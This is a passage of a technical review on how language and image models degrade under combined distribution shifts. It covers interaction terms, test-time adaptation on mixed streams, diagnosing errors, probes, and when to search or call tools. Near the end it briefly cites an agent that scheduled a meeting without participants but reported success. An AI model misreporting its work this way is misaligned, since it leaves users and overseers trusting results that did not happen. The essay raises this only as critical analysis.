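Unfamiliar wording, missing facts, long calculations and changed tools can all occur in the same conversation. Wang and colleagues give the example of a clinician asking about a new drug for unfamiliar patients in an unusual format. They claim that methods designed for one kind of shift "degrade super-additively" when several coincide, meaning that the combined damage is greater than the sum of the damage from each shift alone. If that were generally true, testing one shift at a time would make models look safer than they are.

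### Combined inputs and mixed streams

Wang and colleagues define a compositional shift as one in which training data and data in use differ along several axes at once. This definition covers two situations that behave quite differently. A combined input, such as the clinician's question, has several shifts in a single prompt. In a mixed stream, each input may have only one shift, but the shift varies from one input to the next. A public chatbot might receive a question in Scots, then one about yesterday's news, then a twenty-digit multiplication.

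For a model that doesn't adapt, accuracy on a mixed stream is easy to predict. If a share πᵢ of the inputs has shift i, and the model answers a fraction aᵢ of those correctly, its accuracy on the whole stream is

Σᵢ πᵢaᵢ.

If a model is 70% accurate on half of its inputs and 60% accurate on the other half, its overall accuracy is 65%. Mixing the inputs doesn't reduce accuracy further, because the model processes each input separately. This no longer holds if the system updates its weights during use, since an update made for one user's question also affects the answer to the next.

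When two shifts affect the same question, a model's accuracy can't be calculated from its accuracy under each shift alone, so evaluators have to measure it directly.

### What counts as worse than the sum

Let Y₀ be a model's accuracy on unshifted inputs, Y_A and Y_B its accuracy under each shift alone, and Y_AB its accuracy under both. The interaction term is the measured result minus the result predicted by adding the separate effects:

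I = Y_AB − [Y₀ + (Y_A − Y₀) + (Y_B − Y₀)] = Y_AB − Y_A − Y_B + Y₀.

A negative value means that the combination did worse than predicted.

Suppose a model scores 90% on unshifted questions, 70% under shift A and 60% under shift B. Adding the losses of 20 and 30 points gives a predicted accuracy of 40% under both shifts together. Other rules for combining the losses give very different predictions. The last column of the table compares a measured accuracy of 45% with each rule's prediction.

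| Rule | Calculation | Prediction | A measured 45% is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the losses | 90 − 20 − 30 | 40% | 5 points better |
| Multiply the shares retained | 90 × (70/90) × (60/90) | 46.7% | 1.7 points worse |
| Let the worse shift dominate | the lower of 70 and 60 | 60% | 15 points worse |
| Multiply the changes in the odds | odds of 9 become 7/18 | 28% | 17 points better |

The last rule underlies logistic regression, a standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes. The rule compares the odds of a right answer, which are 9 to 1 without a shift, 7 to 3 under A and 3 to 2 under B.

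The first three rules make different assumptions about how much the questions affected by each shift overlap. For example, a model might answer 90 of 100 questions correctly with no shift, then miss 20 of those 90 under shift A alone and 30 under shift B alone. If the two groups of missed questions don't overlap, the model still answers 40 correctly under both shifts. If the groups are independent, they share about seven questions, and about 47 answers stay correct. If shift B's group includes all of shift A's, 60 stay correct.

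A score below 40% would therefore be strong evidence of a new problem. If neither shift turns a wrong answer into a right one, such a score means that the model must answer some questions correctly under each shift alone but get them wrong under both together. Scores between 40% and 60% can result simply from how much the failures under each shift overlap.

The interaction term is also hard to interpret when shifts are severe. Suppose a model scores 90% on a four-option test, 45% under shift A and 40% under shift B. Adding the two losses predicts −5% under both shifts together, but guessing would score 25%. The interaction term is therefore strongly positive even if the combined shifts have reduced the model to guessing.

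### The evidence from image classifiers

The only source that Wang and colleagues cite for super-additive damage is *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (Wiles, Gowal and colleagues, 2021). Its authors trained more than 85,000 image classifiers, using 19 methods and six datasets. One dataset contains coloured shapes, and the task is to name the shape. Wiles and colleagues created three kinds of shift by choosing which training images to include:

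- Under spurious correlation, almost every training image pairs a given shape with a given colour, so a classifier can learn to name the colour.
- Under low-data drift, the training set contains only a handful of images in one of the colours.
- Under unseen data shift, it contains none in that colour.

In the test set, every pairing of shape and colour is equally common.

The citation doesn't support the claim, because the experiments apply these shifts one at a time, as the appendix that defines them for each dataset confirms. The closest they come to a combination is low-data drift with wrong labels added to the training set, or with fewer training images overall. Wiles and colleagues compare how well the methods do under those conditions, but they don't calculate an interaction. They call the three shifts building blocks for more complex ones, but they don't construct any of the more complex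 shifts.

It does support Wang and colleagues' more modest argument that different shifts call for different responses. Generating extra training images with altered colours worked best against spurious correlation, while pretraining on a large collection of photographs worked best against low-data drift.

Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, did combine the same three shifts, applying them to different attributes of the same images. In one case, 99% of the training images show a red square, a yellow ellipse or a blue heart, the other 1% break this pattern, and every background is orange or green. The test set includes every pairing of shape and colour, as well as purple backgrounds. They trained over 100,000 models, covering 26 methods and 168 pairs of training and test sets. Five datasets supplied 33 pairs each, nine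 with a single shift and 24 with two or three, and three collections of real-world images supplied the rest.

Combinations were harder than single shifts on average, and three shifts were harder than two. But adding other shifts to a spurious correlation hardly lowered accuracy further, and a spurious correlation alone was harder than the other two shifts together. These results fit the rule that the worse shift dominates, and they show sub-additive rather than super-additive damage.

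The coloured shapes suggest a reason. A classifier that has learned to rely only on colour will get a third of the test images right, the same as guessing, because each of the three shapes appears equally often in each of three colours. An unfamiliar background can't do much more harm to a classifier that already ignores shape.

Jeon and colleagues don't calculate an interaction term either, which limits what their results show. The number of training images also differed greatly between shifts in some datasets, from 127 to 1,600 in one, so they compared shifts mainly on the coloured shapes and a set of celebrity photographs, where the numbers were nearly equal.

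They also found that methods which helped against one shift tended to help against the others, regardless of which shift they were designed for. Simple random changes to the training images did best overall. One version raised average accuracy on the five controlled datasets from 62.4% to 71.5% for networks trained from scratch.

Jeon and colleagues also used photographs from automatic wildlife cameras, which combine new camera locations with rare species, to test models that accept both images and text. LLaVA-1.5, an open model, identified 4.6% of the animals correctly without further training and 91.1% after fine-tuning on labelled photographs. Another model, InstructBLIP, improved only from 1.9% to 12.1%. The LLaVA result shows that a combination of shifts doesn't by itself put a task above the coverage ceiling, although Wang and colleagues list combined shifts among the failures that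 no adjustment of the model can fix. Fine-tuning had correct labels to learn from, however, which test-time adaptation lacks.

### Combined demands in a prompt

*Brittlebench* found that pairs of typing and spacing disturbances harmed language models more than single ones, but that doesn't show whether the damage exceeded the sum. Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026), in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, calculated the interaction directly. They gave five OpenAI models 164 short Python problems and varied three features of the prompt:

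- The model could answer freely, or it had to put the code inside JSON or XML, two formats that other programs can read.
- The prompt assigned no role, a generic developer role, or that of a senior Python developer with 15 years of experience.
- The request had no special urgency, asked for care because the task mattered, or described an emergency that threatened someone's job.

Three options for each feature give 27 conditions and, across all models and problems, 22,140 answers. A program extracted the code from each answer and ran it against hundreds of tests. Eight of the conditions combine a format, a role and some urgency. For these, the interaction is

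I = Y_all − Y_format − Y_role − Y_urgency + 2Y₀,

where Y_all is the accuracy with all three demands, the next three terms are the accuracies with one demand each, and Y₀ is the accuracy with the plain prompt.

| Model | Plain prompt (%) | Lowest and highest of 27 conditions (%) | Average interaction (points) | Combinations more than 2 points below prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 73.8 | 70.1 to 84.8 | −7.6 | 8 of 8 |
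| GPT-4o | 79.3 | 75.0 to 87.8 | −4.2 | 5 of 8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 87.2 | 83.5 to 90.2 | +1.7 | 0 of 8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.6 | 84.8 to 90.9 | +1.3 | 2 of 8 |
| o3-mini | 59.8 | 59.8 to 91.5 | not calculated | not calculated |

Jadhav and colleagues call the pattern in the two GPT-4o models super-additive degradation. The largest interaction was −12.2 points, when GPT-4o-mini had to use JSON, play the senior developer and treat the task as important. Even so, the model solved 120 of the 164 problems in this condition, only one fewer than with the plain prompt.

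The gap arises because most of the demands improved the model's score when applied alone. JSON added nine correct answers, and the published predictions imply that moderate urgency added 14 and the senior role removed four. Adding these changes to 121 gives a prediction of 140 correct answers, 20 more than the model achieved. The shortfall therefore reflects gains that did not add up when the demands were combined, rather than harms that compounded.

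The other combinations confirm this. GPT-4o-mini averaged 78.4% across the eight conditions with all three demands, 4.6 points above its score with the plain prompt, and one of those conditions gave its highest score, 84.8%. GPT-4o never fell below its plain-prompt score with all three demands. A developer who tested each demand separately would have overestimated the improvement from combining them, but combining them would rarely have lowered the score.

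The plain prompt's score, Y₀, also has an outsized influence on these results because it counts twice in the formula. If a model happened to solve five fewer problems than usual on the plain prompt, Y₀ would drop by three points and all eight of the model's interactions would come out six points too low. Jadhav and colleagues tested some pairs of conditions for statistical significance, but not the interactions themselves. Their clearest result for GPT-4o-mini compares its best single-demand condition (82.9%) with its worst three-demand condition (73.2%). Picking the two extremes makes a large difference more likely. When they compared JSON alone with the same three demands, the difference did not reach the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.076).

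The choice between JSON and XML shows how an interaction term can mislead. In GPT-4o-mini, the average interaction was −10.7 points with JSON and −4.6 with XML, so the researchers suggested XML as the safer format. In GPT-4o the order reversed, with about −1.1 for JSON and −7.3 for XML, but XML still gave the higher accuracy. Its interaction looked worse only because adding the separate gains predicted an accuracy of 92% to 95%, which XML would have had to reach to avoid a negative interaction.

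The GPT-4.1 models were steadier. Jadhav and colleagues attribute this to "architecture", noting that OpenAI trained these models to follow instructions more closely. The models' high starting scores may also contribute. A model that already solves nearly 90% of the problems gains little from any single demand, so the additive prediction stays close to the plain-prompt score and can't fall far short.

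o3-mini, a model that reasons before it answers, did better with structured output. JSON and XML brought it to about 88%, which the paper counts as a gain of roughly 11 points. Its score with the plain prompt was so low that each kind of demand appeared to add 20 to 30 points by itself. Adding three such gains would predict an accuracy of at least 119%, so the researchers left the model out of the interaction analysis. They suggest that a fixed format gives the model's reasoning a template to fill. But roles and urgency supply no template and seemed to help as well, so something may have gone wrong with the plain prompt, such as the extraction of code from free-form answers.

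All five models are more than a year and a half old, and the tests cover only short Python functions. JSON, assigned roles and urgent language are common in prompts, so they are a mild shift at most. The tests don't show what happens when a missing fact coincides with an unfamiliar format.

### When one shift blocks the remedy for another

A missing fact and odd wording can interact through the remedy. For example, a model might answer 90% of questions about old facts correctly when the wording is familiar and 80% when it is odd. These numbers, like the others in the table, are invented.

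| System | New fact, familiar wording | New fact, odd wording | Additive prediction | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without retrieval | 5% | 4% | −5% | +9 points |
| With retrieval | 80% | 55% | 70% | −15 points |

Without retrieval, the model hardly ever knows the new fact, so the question's wording makes almost no difference. The wording matters a great deal once retrieval is added, because the search program uses it to find the right page for the model to read. Retrieval has raised accuracy on the hardest questions by 51 points and also turned a positive interaction into a negative one.

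The tests by Perçin and colleagues support this mechanism, since light typos did most of their damage through the search. In the clinician's case, the unusual format might keep the search program from recognizing the drug's name. Rewriting the question before searching could fix this, but searching first and adapting the model afterwards would not, so the order of the remedies can matter as much as which ones are chosen.

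A negative interaction alone is no reason to avoid a remedy, because users notice the model's accuracy, not the interaction. The interaction only helps explain where the remaining errors come from.

### Adapting to damaged images and damaged text

Adaptation can fail in a distinct way when two parts of an input are damaged to different degrees. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Majorization-Guided Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language Models under Modality-Specific Shift* using CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing it with short text descriptions of the possible classes. They damaged the images with noise, blur, fog and similar effects at the highest standard severity. They also changed the descriptions' context, word forms and spelling, but not which class each one meant.

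The table gives accuracy in percent on the ImageNet collection of photographs.

| Method | Damaged images | Disturbed text | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 25.5 | 58.0 | 21.7 |
| Lower the entropy only | 26.4 | 55.4 | 21.7 |
| SAR | 29.7 | 56.8 | 25.6 |
| MG-MTTA, the researchers' method | 26.3 | 66.5 | 26.3 |
| BATCLIP | 30.7 | 60.6 | 29.3 |

The paper doesn't give Y₀, the accuracy on undamaged inputs, but MG-MTTA's 66.5% with disturbed text is a reasonable stand-in. Adding the unadapted model's separate losses then predicts an accuracy of about 17% when both parts are damaged. Multiplying the shares of accuracy it retained predicts about 22%, close to the measured 21.7%. The combined loss was therefore smaller than the sum of the separate losses, and about what two unrelated problems would cause.

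The gains from adaptation also held up when the shifts were combined. BATCLIP, which adapts how the model represents images and text and how it aligns the two, gained 5.3 points on damaged images, 2.6 on disturbed text, and 7.6 on both together, close to the sum. So at least one method that adjusts the model didn't lose more under a combined shift than the sum of its losses under each shift alone.

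Lowering entropy alone was useless here, and the reason is easy to see with two classes. The version of CLIP in this experiment produces one set of scores from the image and another from the text, and combines them with a weight α between 0 and 1:

combined score = α · (image score) + (1 − α) · (text score).

Suppose the text favours the right class by 2 units and the damaged image favours the wrong one by 3. If the image has weight α and the text 1 − α, the right class leads by 2(1 − α) − 3α = 2 − 5α, and wins only if α is below 0.4. At α = 0.5, the model assigns the wrong class a probability of 62%. From there, the smallest change in α that lowers entropy gives the image even more weight. By α = 1, the wrong class would have a probability of 95%.

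In a separate test with both parts damaged, Chen and colleagues found that entropy-only adaptation made 58.6% of predictions wrong and more confident than before. Their method reduced this to 49.1%.

MG-MTTA leaves the image and text networks alone and adapts only the small module that chooses α. It keeps a running average of each side's recent confident predictions and measures how far the current prediction departs from it, comparing only how spread out the probabilities are. If ρ_v is the departure for the image and ρ_t the departure for the text, the method aims for weights in the ratio

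(image weight) / (text weight) = e^{τ(ρ_t − ρ_v)},

where τ controls how strongly it reacts. When the two sides disagree about the classes, the method shifts more weight towards the side with the smaller departure. Only then does lowering the entropy sharpen the combined prediction.

This helped most when the text was disturbed and the images were clean, raising accuracy by 8.5 points. The gain was 4.6 points when both were disturbed and almost nothing when only the images were. The comparison also ignores which classes the probabilities belong to, so text or image predictions that confidently confuse cats with dogs can look perfectly reliable. Of the text predictions that the method rated as more reliable, 73% were wrong. If the damage has destroyed the evidence in both the text and the images, no choice of weights can restore it.

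### Adapting on a mixed stream

A mixed stream is hard to adapt to even if each input has only one shift, because all the inputs share the same adapted weights. The standard test uses ImageNet-C, which contains photographs with 15 kinds of artificial damage. The model can adapt to each kind separately or to all of them shuffled together. In *MoETTA*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) cite MGTTA, a strong method whose accuracy falls from 71.3% in the separate setting to 65.9% in the mixed one.

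One cause is that different kinds of damage require different changes to the weights. Fan and colleagues used Tent to adapt a model to each kind, then compared the directions in which the weights had moved using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two changes point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and negative when they oppose each other. The average similarity was 0.69, but the change for one kind of damage had a similarity close to 0 with the changes for some of the others.

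A simple calculation shows what this costs. Suppose n kinds of damage each call for a change of the same size, and every pair has similarity c. If the system applies the average of these changes, the progress it makes in each preferred direction is a fraction

(1 + (n − 1)c) / n

of what a separate adaptation would achieve. With 15 kinds and c = 0.69, the fraction is about 71%. With two kinds at right angles, it is 50%. The shared change is therefore a compromise that still helps most inputs, and "conflicting gradients" is too strong a description of the average case. It fits better where the similarity is near zero or below.

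In some networks, another cause is that the statistics used for normalisation mix different shifts together. Batch normalisation rescales each internal value using its mean and variance over a whole batch of inputs. If a value averages 0 on foggy images and 4 on dark ones, with a variance of 1 in each group, a batch with equal numbers of both has a mean of 2 and a variance of 5. A typical foggy image then gets a rescaled value of −0.89 and a typical dark one +0.89, although each would get 0 if the network normalised the groups separately. Language models don't have this problem, because they normalise the numbers at each position in the text independently. The vision transformer (ViT) that Fan and colleagues used for most of their tests doesn't have it either, so mixed statistics can't explain its losses.

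Confident errors also spread further in a mixed stream. If the model is confidently wrong about snowy images, lowering entropy reinforces the mistake in weights the model also uses for blurred ones. EATA's filter for confident predictions is meant to prevent this, but from a mixed stream it may select mostly mildly damaged images, so the model adapts least to the severely damaged ones.

### Remedies for mixed streams

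SAR, a method that Niu and colleagues published in 2023, addresses unreliable updates. It skips inputs with uncertain predictions and looks for weights at which the entropy stays low even after a small disturbance:

minimise over θ the largest value of H(θ + δ) with ‖δ‖ ≤ r,

where H is the average entropy, δ is the disturbance and r limits its size. The idea is that a single bad update is less likely to push such weights into collapse. SAR still makes one shared set of changes for all inputs.

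MoETTA provides several alternative sets of changes to the model. A normalisation layer in a vision transformer rescales its input, multiplies it by learned numbers, γ₀, and adds other learned numbers, β₀. MoETTA keeps γ₀ and β₀ fixed and adds a few "experts", each with its own small corrections, γ_k and β_k, which start at zero.

1. A small router in each layer looks at the average of the image's internal representation and picks one expert.
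2. The layer uses γ₀ + γ_k and β₀ + β_k for that image.
3. The method discards images with very uncertain predictions and gives confident ones more weight.
4. It lowers the entropy of the remaining predictions by changing the router and the chosen experts.
5. An extra penalty discourages the router from sending every image to the same expert.

The router receives no labels identifying the kind of damage. In the experiments, the experts' corrections became more different from one another during adaptation, especially in the early layers.

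The table compares percent accuracy on mixed streams. The wider mixture adds drawings, artistic renditions and deliberately difficult photographs to the 15 kinds of damage. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network, unlike the transformer.

| Method | ViT, 15 kinds of damage | ViT, wider mixture | ConvNeXt, 15 kinds of damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 55.5 | 54.2 | 54.8 |
| Tent | 63.2 | 61.0 | 58.9 |
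| SAR | 60.8 | 58.7 | 61.7 |
| EATA | 64.3 | 62.0 | 64.5 |
| BECoTTA | 61.6 | 59.1 | 50.2 |
| MGTTA | 66.2 | 63.0 | not tested |
| MoETTA | 67.2 | 65.1 | 67.4 |

Every method improved on the unadapted transformer, including Tent, which makes no allowance for mixed streams. Mixing the inputs therefore reduced the benefit of adaptation without eliminating it. The exception is BECoTTA on ConvNeXt, which fell below the unadapted network and, on the wider mixture, dropped to an average of 28.3%, with large differences between runs. BECoTTA also uses experts, so having several of them evidently does not guarantee stability.

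SAR did worse than Tent on the transformer but better on ConvNeXt, and it took nearly twice as long as Tent. MoETTA took only slightly longer than Tent, about two and a half times as long as running the model without adaptation.

MoETTA beat the best competing method on the transformer by one to two points. This comparison with properly tuned rivals is a better guide to what the experts contribute than the paper's component test, in which average accuracy fell from 66.2% to 22.4% when Fan and colleagues removed the experts. The version without experts did much worse than Tent and even worse than no adaptation, so its settings were probably unsuitable. The penalty for uneven routing does seem essential to this design, since accuracy fell to 21.3% without it.

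Another test added undamaged photographs to the wider mixture to see whether adaptation made the model worse at what it already did well. MoETTA scored 66.2% on this stream, compared with 55.9% for the unadapted transformer. These figures cover the whole stream, so they don't show how accuracy changed on the undamaged photographs alone.

### From image streams to language models

These results don't carry over directly to chatbots. An image classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels, and all the inputs in these streams belong to the same task. A chatbot's users may ask for a poem, a diagnosis and a computer program within the same minute, and the changes to the model that help with those requests might have much less in common than the changes that help with fog and blur.

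The main experiments with TLM and SyTTA avoided the problem by adapting language models to one subject at a time. A public service would have to detect each change of subject before it could adapt this way, and with many users at once, the subject might change with every message.

Some kinds of interference may be worse in text. Ding describes a shared preference for one answer, which votes from unrelated questions could strengthen in majority-vote training. But sharing weights can also spread useful habits, as TTRL's gains across benchmarks suggest.

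If the system resets the model after every prompt, as SLOT does, accuracy on the stream returns to the average accuracy across the separate shifts, but a prompt that combines several shifts gets no easier.

Keeping a separate adapted copy for each kind of input would preserve more of the learning, and LoRA's matrices are small enough to make this practical. The system would still have to send each prompt to the right copy, and no copy would contain the answer to the question about yesterday's news.

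## Telling the shifts apart and choosing a response

A wrong answer rarely shows why the model went wrong. It may have misread the wording, lacked a fact, miscalculated, or done all three. A developer or the system itself has to find the cause before choosing a remedy.

### Finding the cause by changing one thing at a time

Developers who know the correct answers can find the cause of a model's errors by experiment. They rerun each question the model got wrong once unchanged, once in plainer wording, once with the needed passage in the prompt, and once with a calculator. If only the passage restores accuracy, the model probably lacked a fact. The unchanged run is a baseline, because a model whose answers vary will get some questions right on a second attempt.

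This test can miss a combined shift. If a question needs both a new fact and an exact calculation, the model may still get it wrong when given only the passage or only the calculator. Developers can catch such cases by giving the model all the help at once, then removing one kind at a time to see when the error returns.

For each change, let Δ be the error rate without it minus the error rate with it. A positive Δ shows that the change helps, but Boman (2026) points out in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference* that it doesn't rule out other causes. An added passage might state the result of a sum, so the model doesn't have to calculate it, and a plainer question might give away a fact. Each change therefore has to provide help that is as narrow as possible.

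Alkiek, Jurgens and Vydiswaran ran a test of this kind on four small models in *Instruction Retrieval at Inference Time for Small Language Models* (2025). They asked each question five times to separate the questions a model always got wrong from those it sometimes got right. Then they tried longer reasoning, a majority vote, and background knowledge written by GPT-5. On medical exam questions, the background knowledge fixed 20% of the always-wrong questions, beyond what unchanged reruns fixed. Longer reasoning and voting each fixed less than 7%, and helped mainly on questions the model sometimes got right.

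Consistent failure therefore suggests missing knowledge, though most of the questions that were always answered incorrectly stayed that way with every remedy the researchers tried. But a failed remedy doesn't rule out the cause it was meant to address. Retrieval, for example, may not have supplied the missing fact, since GPT-5 judged that the retrieved text contained the deciding fact for only 77% of the test questions.

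*Brittlebench* degraded the wording of questions and measured the effect on performance. *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* (2025) instead supplied models with an understanding of questions that were not in English. Accuracy rose, especially for languages with little training data, so the models' errors came partly from misunderstanding the question.

The largest experiment, reported in *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (Jin, Du and colleagues, 2026), ran four models on nine benchmarks nearly 900,000 times, changing one part of the system at a time. On one reading test, an 18-word instruction to return the shortest answer raised Qwen3.5 9B's score by 66 points. Little of that gain was in ability, because 96% of the model's original responses already contained the right answer. Those responses were full sentences, and the scoring program accepted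 only exact matches.

Jin and colleagues also labelled many of the failures by cause before checking which remedies worked. Returning the error message and allowing up to three retries fixed 33.5% of execution failures, such as malformed tool calls. The best alternative that kept the same model fixed 18.4%. In 59.7% of comparisons, however, no single change they tried worked. Some of those failures may have had several causes, and others may have had a cause that none of the changes addressed.

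Some failures don't fit the scheme of wording, facts and calculation. In *ChemExplain*, Chen, Baker and colleagues (2026) asked models which feature of a pictured molecule explains an observed effect, then read the models' reasoning. They attributed 71.4% of the strongest model's errors to crediting the wrong feature, and the rest to misreading the picture or not knowing the chemistry.

### Signals without an answer key

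Users' questions arrive without correct answers attached, so a live system has to rely on indirect signs of trouble.

The sign that takes the least computation to check is token uncertainty, measured by the entropy of the next-token probabilities or by the probability of the chosen answer. It misses confident errors, including outdated facts that appeared thousands of times in the training data. It can also raise false alarms, because entropy is high when a model splits probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris", even though both answers name the same city.

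Asking the same question several times and comparing the meanings of the answers, rather than their wording, avoids that confusion. But it multiplies the compute required and misses any mistake the model makes every time.

A date in the question is different because it also points to a remedy. If a model's cutoff is June and the question concerns the following November, the system should search, however confident the model is. But this rule misses questions like "What is the current interest rate?", which contain no date. It also misses questions about a law that changed a month before the cutoff, though that change may be missing from the model's memory too. And it triggers needless searches, for example for the date of next year's Cinco de Mayo.

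A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property from a model's internal activations. It can detect information that doesn't appear in the model's text. Training one requires labelled examples and access to the activations, and users of commercial models don't have that access. A probe may also stop working when the inputs change.

### A probe under single and combined shifts

Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari tested this last risk in *Legible Failures* (2026). Each prompt paired eight nouns with eight action words, added a block of random tokens, and asked which action word went with one of the nouns. They used 16 open models with 410 million to 14 billion weights, and trained a probe on each model to read the correct word from its activations.

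When a model answered wrongly, the probe still found the correct word about 32% of the time on average, compared with 12.5% for picking one of the eight words at random. So in some failures, the model had registered the information but did not use it. In a separate test of six models, accuracy rose by about 20 points on average when the pair that the probe had read was repeated just before the question.

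To detect errors, Ravulapalli and colleagues compared the probe's word with the model's answer and treated disagreement as a warning. They measured how well this worked by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a better score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The method scored 0.079 higher than the model's own confidence and 0.065 higher than agreement among 16 samples. Entropy, which needs no probe, scored only 0.025 lower than the method, a difference that could be due to chance.

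They then froze the probes of six models and changed the task. The table shows by how much the method still outperformed the model's own confidence.

| Change to the task | Average lead in AUROC | Lowest and highest of six models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.120 | 0.018 to 0.206 |
| New nouns and action words | 0.110 | 0.039 to 0.174 |
| New distracting text | 0.104 | 0.032 to 0.184 |
| New level of interference | 0.086 | 0.040 to 0.134 |
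| New words and new text | 0.074 | −0.081 to 0.177 |
| New level and new text | 0.073 | −0.149 to 0.183 |

The probe's average lead over a rival signal shrank under combined shifts, but one model, OLMoE-1B-7B, accounts for the drop. The other five models averaged a lead of 0.110 under single shifts, and 0.105 and 0.118 under the two combinations. Combining shifts therefore didn't generally make the probe fail, although these leads don't show how reliable its warnings remained in absolute terms.

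The task is also artificial, with one-word answers that are always in the prompt. Such a probe can't reveal a fact that is in neither the prompt nor the weights.

### Differences the text doesn't reveal

Two people in different countries might type the same question about the interest they owe, and the correct answers would differ, but no signal computed from the text could distinguish the two cases.

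In *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026) study how such hidden variables affect estimates of accuracy. A standard way to predict a model's performance on new data is to reweight old, labelled examples, so that a kind of text three times as common in the new data counts three times as much. This works only if the model's representation of the text captures every relevant difference between the old and new data. It may miss a difference outside the text, such as in the writer's intention, or one that is lost when the text is turned into numbers.

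They bound the resulting error and arrive at a worst-case loss of

adjusted loss + ρ · C_Y · C_D · σ · ν.

Two of the parameters come from the data: σ measures how poorly the visible variables predict the loss, and ν measures how unequal the weights are. C_Y measures how much the hidden variables would improve predictions of the loss, C_D measures how much they would improve predictions of the shift, and ρ measures how closely those two contributions are related. The user has to assume values for C_Y, C_D and ρ because measuring them requires labels from the new data.

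As a test, Lin and colleagues used GPT-4.1's results on a set of competition mathematics problems to predict its results on altered versions. The standard estimate was too optimistic, especially when the alterations changed a problem's logic rather than only surface details such as numbers. The worst-case bound reached the true performance once they assumed strong enough hidden variables, but they used the true answers to find the right strength. The method is therefore better suited for showing the possible error in an estimate than for predicting the actual error. When a single question lacks a detail, the practical response is to ask the user for it.

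### The system that Wang and colleagues propose

Wang and colleagues want systems to use signals like these to choose a response. They call such a system "agentic" if it meets four conditions:

1. Perception: it diagnoses whether an input is out of distribution, and in what way.
2. Strategy selection: it has at least two responses and chooses between them using the diagnosis. At least one must update the model's parameters and at least one must not.
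3. External action: at least one response goes beyond the model itself, for example by searching, running a tool or asking a person.
4. Verification with feedback: it checks its output and, if the check fails, returns to the diagnosis or the choice of response.

When the clinician asked about a new drug, the system would detect a probable gap in its knowledge and an unfamiliar format, split the question into parts, and retrieve the drug's documentation. It would then draft an answer and check it against the documentation. If the two disagreed, it would try again or refer the question to a person.

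The definition is narrow. It excludes a chatbot that always searches before answering, because such a chatbot makes no choice and checks nothing. Read literally, it also excludes a service that searches, calculates and checks its work but never updates any parameters. That would rule out many fixed-weight systems.

Wang and colleagues' formal argument adds little. They define the inputs that an agentic system can handle as the union of those the adjusted model can handle and those it can handle with outside resources. A union always contains each of its parts, and they themselves call the proposition "tautological by design". The argument also has the same weakness as the coverage ceiling, because an input counts as reachable if some sequence of searches and tool calls would lead to a good answer, even if the system would never find it.

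The paper replies to seven objections, and the four most important concern scaling, new failures, cost and rebranding. On scaling, it accepts that larger models cope better with many shifts, but argues that they still lack facts from after the training cutoff. That argument doesn't apply to computation, where newer models keep getting further without help.

They partly concede that searches and tools bring new ways to fail. They respond that people can inspect a retrieved page or a tool's output, whereas a hallucination leaves nothing to inspect. This helps only if someone does the inspecting. The agent that scheduled a meeting without participants reported success, and Jin and colleagues found that 89% of the failures left after error feedback and retries were silent, with nothing in the run to suggest a problem.

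To reduce computation, Wang and colleagues suggest running the full loop only when the diagnosis flags an input, though they add that accuracy matters more than speed in fields such as medicine and law. The amount of computation saved depends on how well low-compute signals work. Jin and colleagues tried running a simple version of a system first and adding error feedback only after it failed. Accuracy was 42.1%, compared with 41.6% when they used feedback every time, but the method used 68% more tokens because the simple version always had to run first.

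One objection to the proposal is that it only renames retrieval, tools and adaptation. Wang and colleagues answer that the value lies in coordinating them, much as a self-driving car is more than cruise control plus lane-keeping. That claim can be tested, and so far the evidence is against choosing a response for each question. Jin and colleagues built one router that chose based on the text of the task, which scored 39.4%, and another that chose based on a predicted type of failure, which scored 40.1%. Using one fixed set-up for everything scored 45.3%. Choosing with hindsight scored 49.2%, so a better router could still improve on the fixed set-up.

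Choosing once for each kind of task worked better. Jin and colleagues ran a small model and a stronger one on 20 labelled tasks from each benchmark, then used the stronger model only for benchmarks where it did better. This scored 57.4%, compared with 53.5% for always using the stronger model, at 36% lower cost. This method also diagnoses the problem by testing a fix, here on a small sample.

### Deciding when to search or call a tool

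Most current systems let the model decide whether to search. *To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared this with fixed rules, using scores from 0 to 1, on 500 requests from real chat logs in which users asked for descriptions of people, things and other subjects.

| Rule | GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Never search | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Always search | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| The model decides | 0.72 | 0.85 |
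| Best choice in hindsight | 0.81 | 0.94 |

GPT-5.5 searched on 32% of the requests and gained nothing from it. GPT-OSS-120B gained from its searches but would have done better by always searching. The hindsight scores overstate what a perfect decision could achieve, because they take the better of two answers to every request. GPT-5.5's answers vary from run to run, so taking the better of two would raise its score even if searching did nothing.

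Searching can also make answers worse. A search improved 44% of GPT-OSS-120B's answers where the model had scored poorly or moderately without searching, but worsened 32% of its answers where it had scored well.

*Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2026) defines a tool as necessary for a question if the model fails at least once in ten attempts without it. By this standard, four small models made the wrong choice about using a tool on 26.5% to 54.0% of arithmetic problems and 30.8% to 41.8% of factual questions. Qwen3 8B's mistakes were mostly unnecessary calculator calls, while Llama 3.2 3B mostly failed to call the calculator when it was needed. The combined rates count both mistakes equally, although an unnecessary call wastes a little time and a missed one risks a wrong answer.

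Probes could often read from these models' activations whether a tool was necessary, and most of the wrong choices arose when the models turned that signal into an action. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) also found a clear internal signal, but asking models to reason about whether they needed a tool gave only limited control over tool use. Wu and colleagues trained small classifiers on model activations, and these generally predicted the need for help more accurately than the models' own reports did. Predicting whether a search would help was harder, since that depends on what the search returns.

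### When to abstain

Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 point, a wrong one costs c points, and declining scores zero. Answering with probability p of being right earns p − (1 − p)c on average, so the system should answer only if

p > c / (1 + c).

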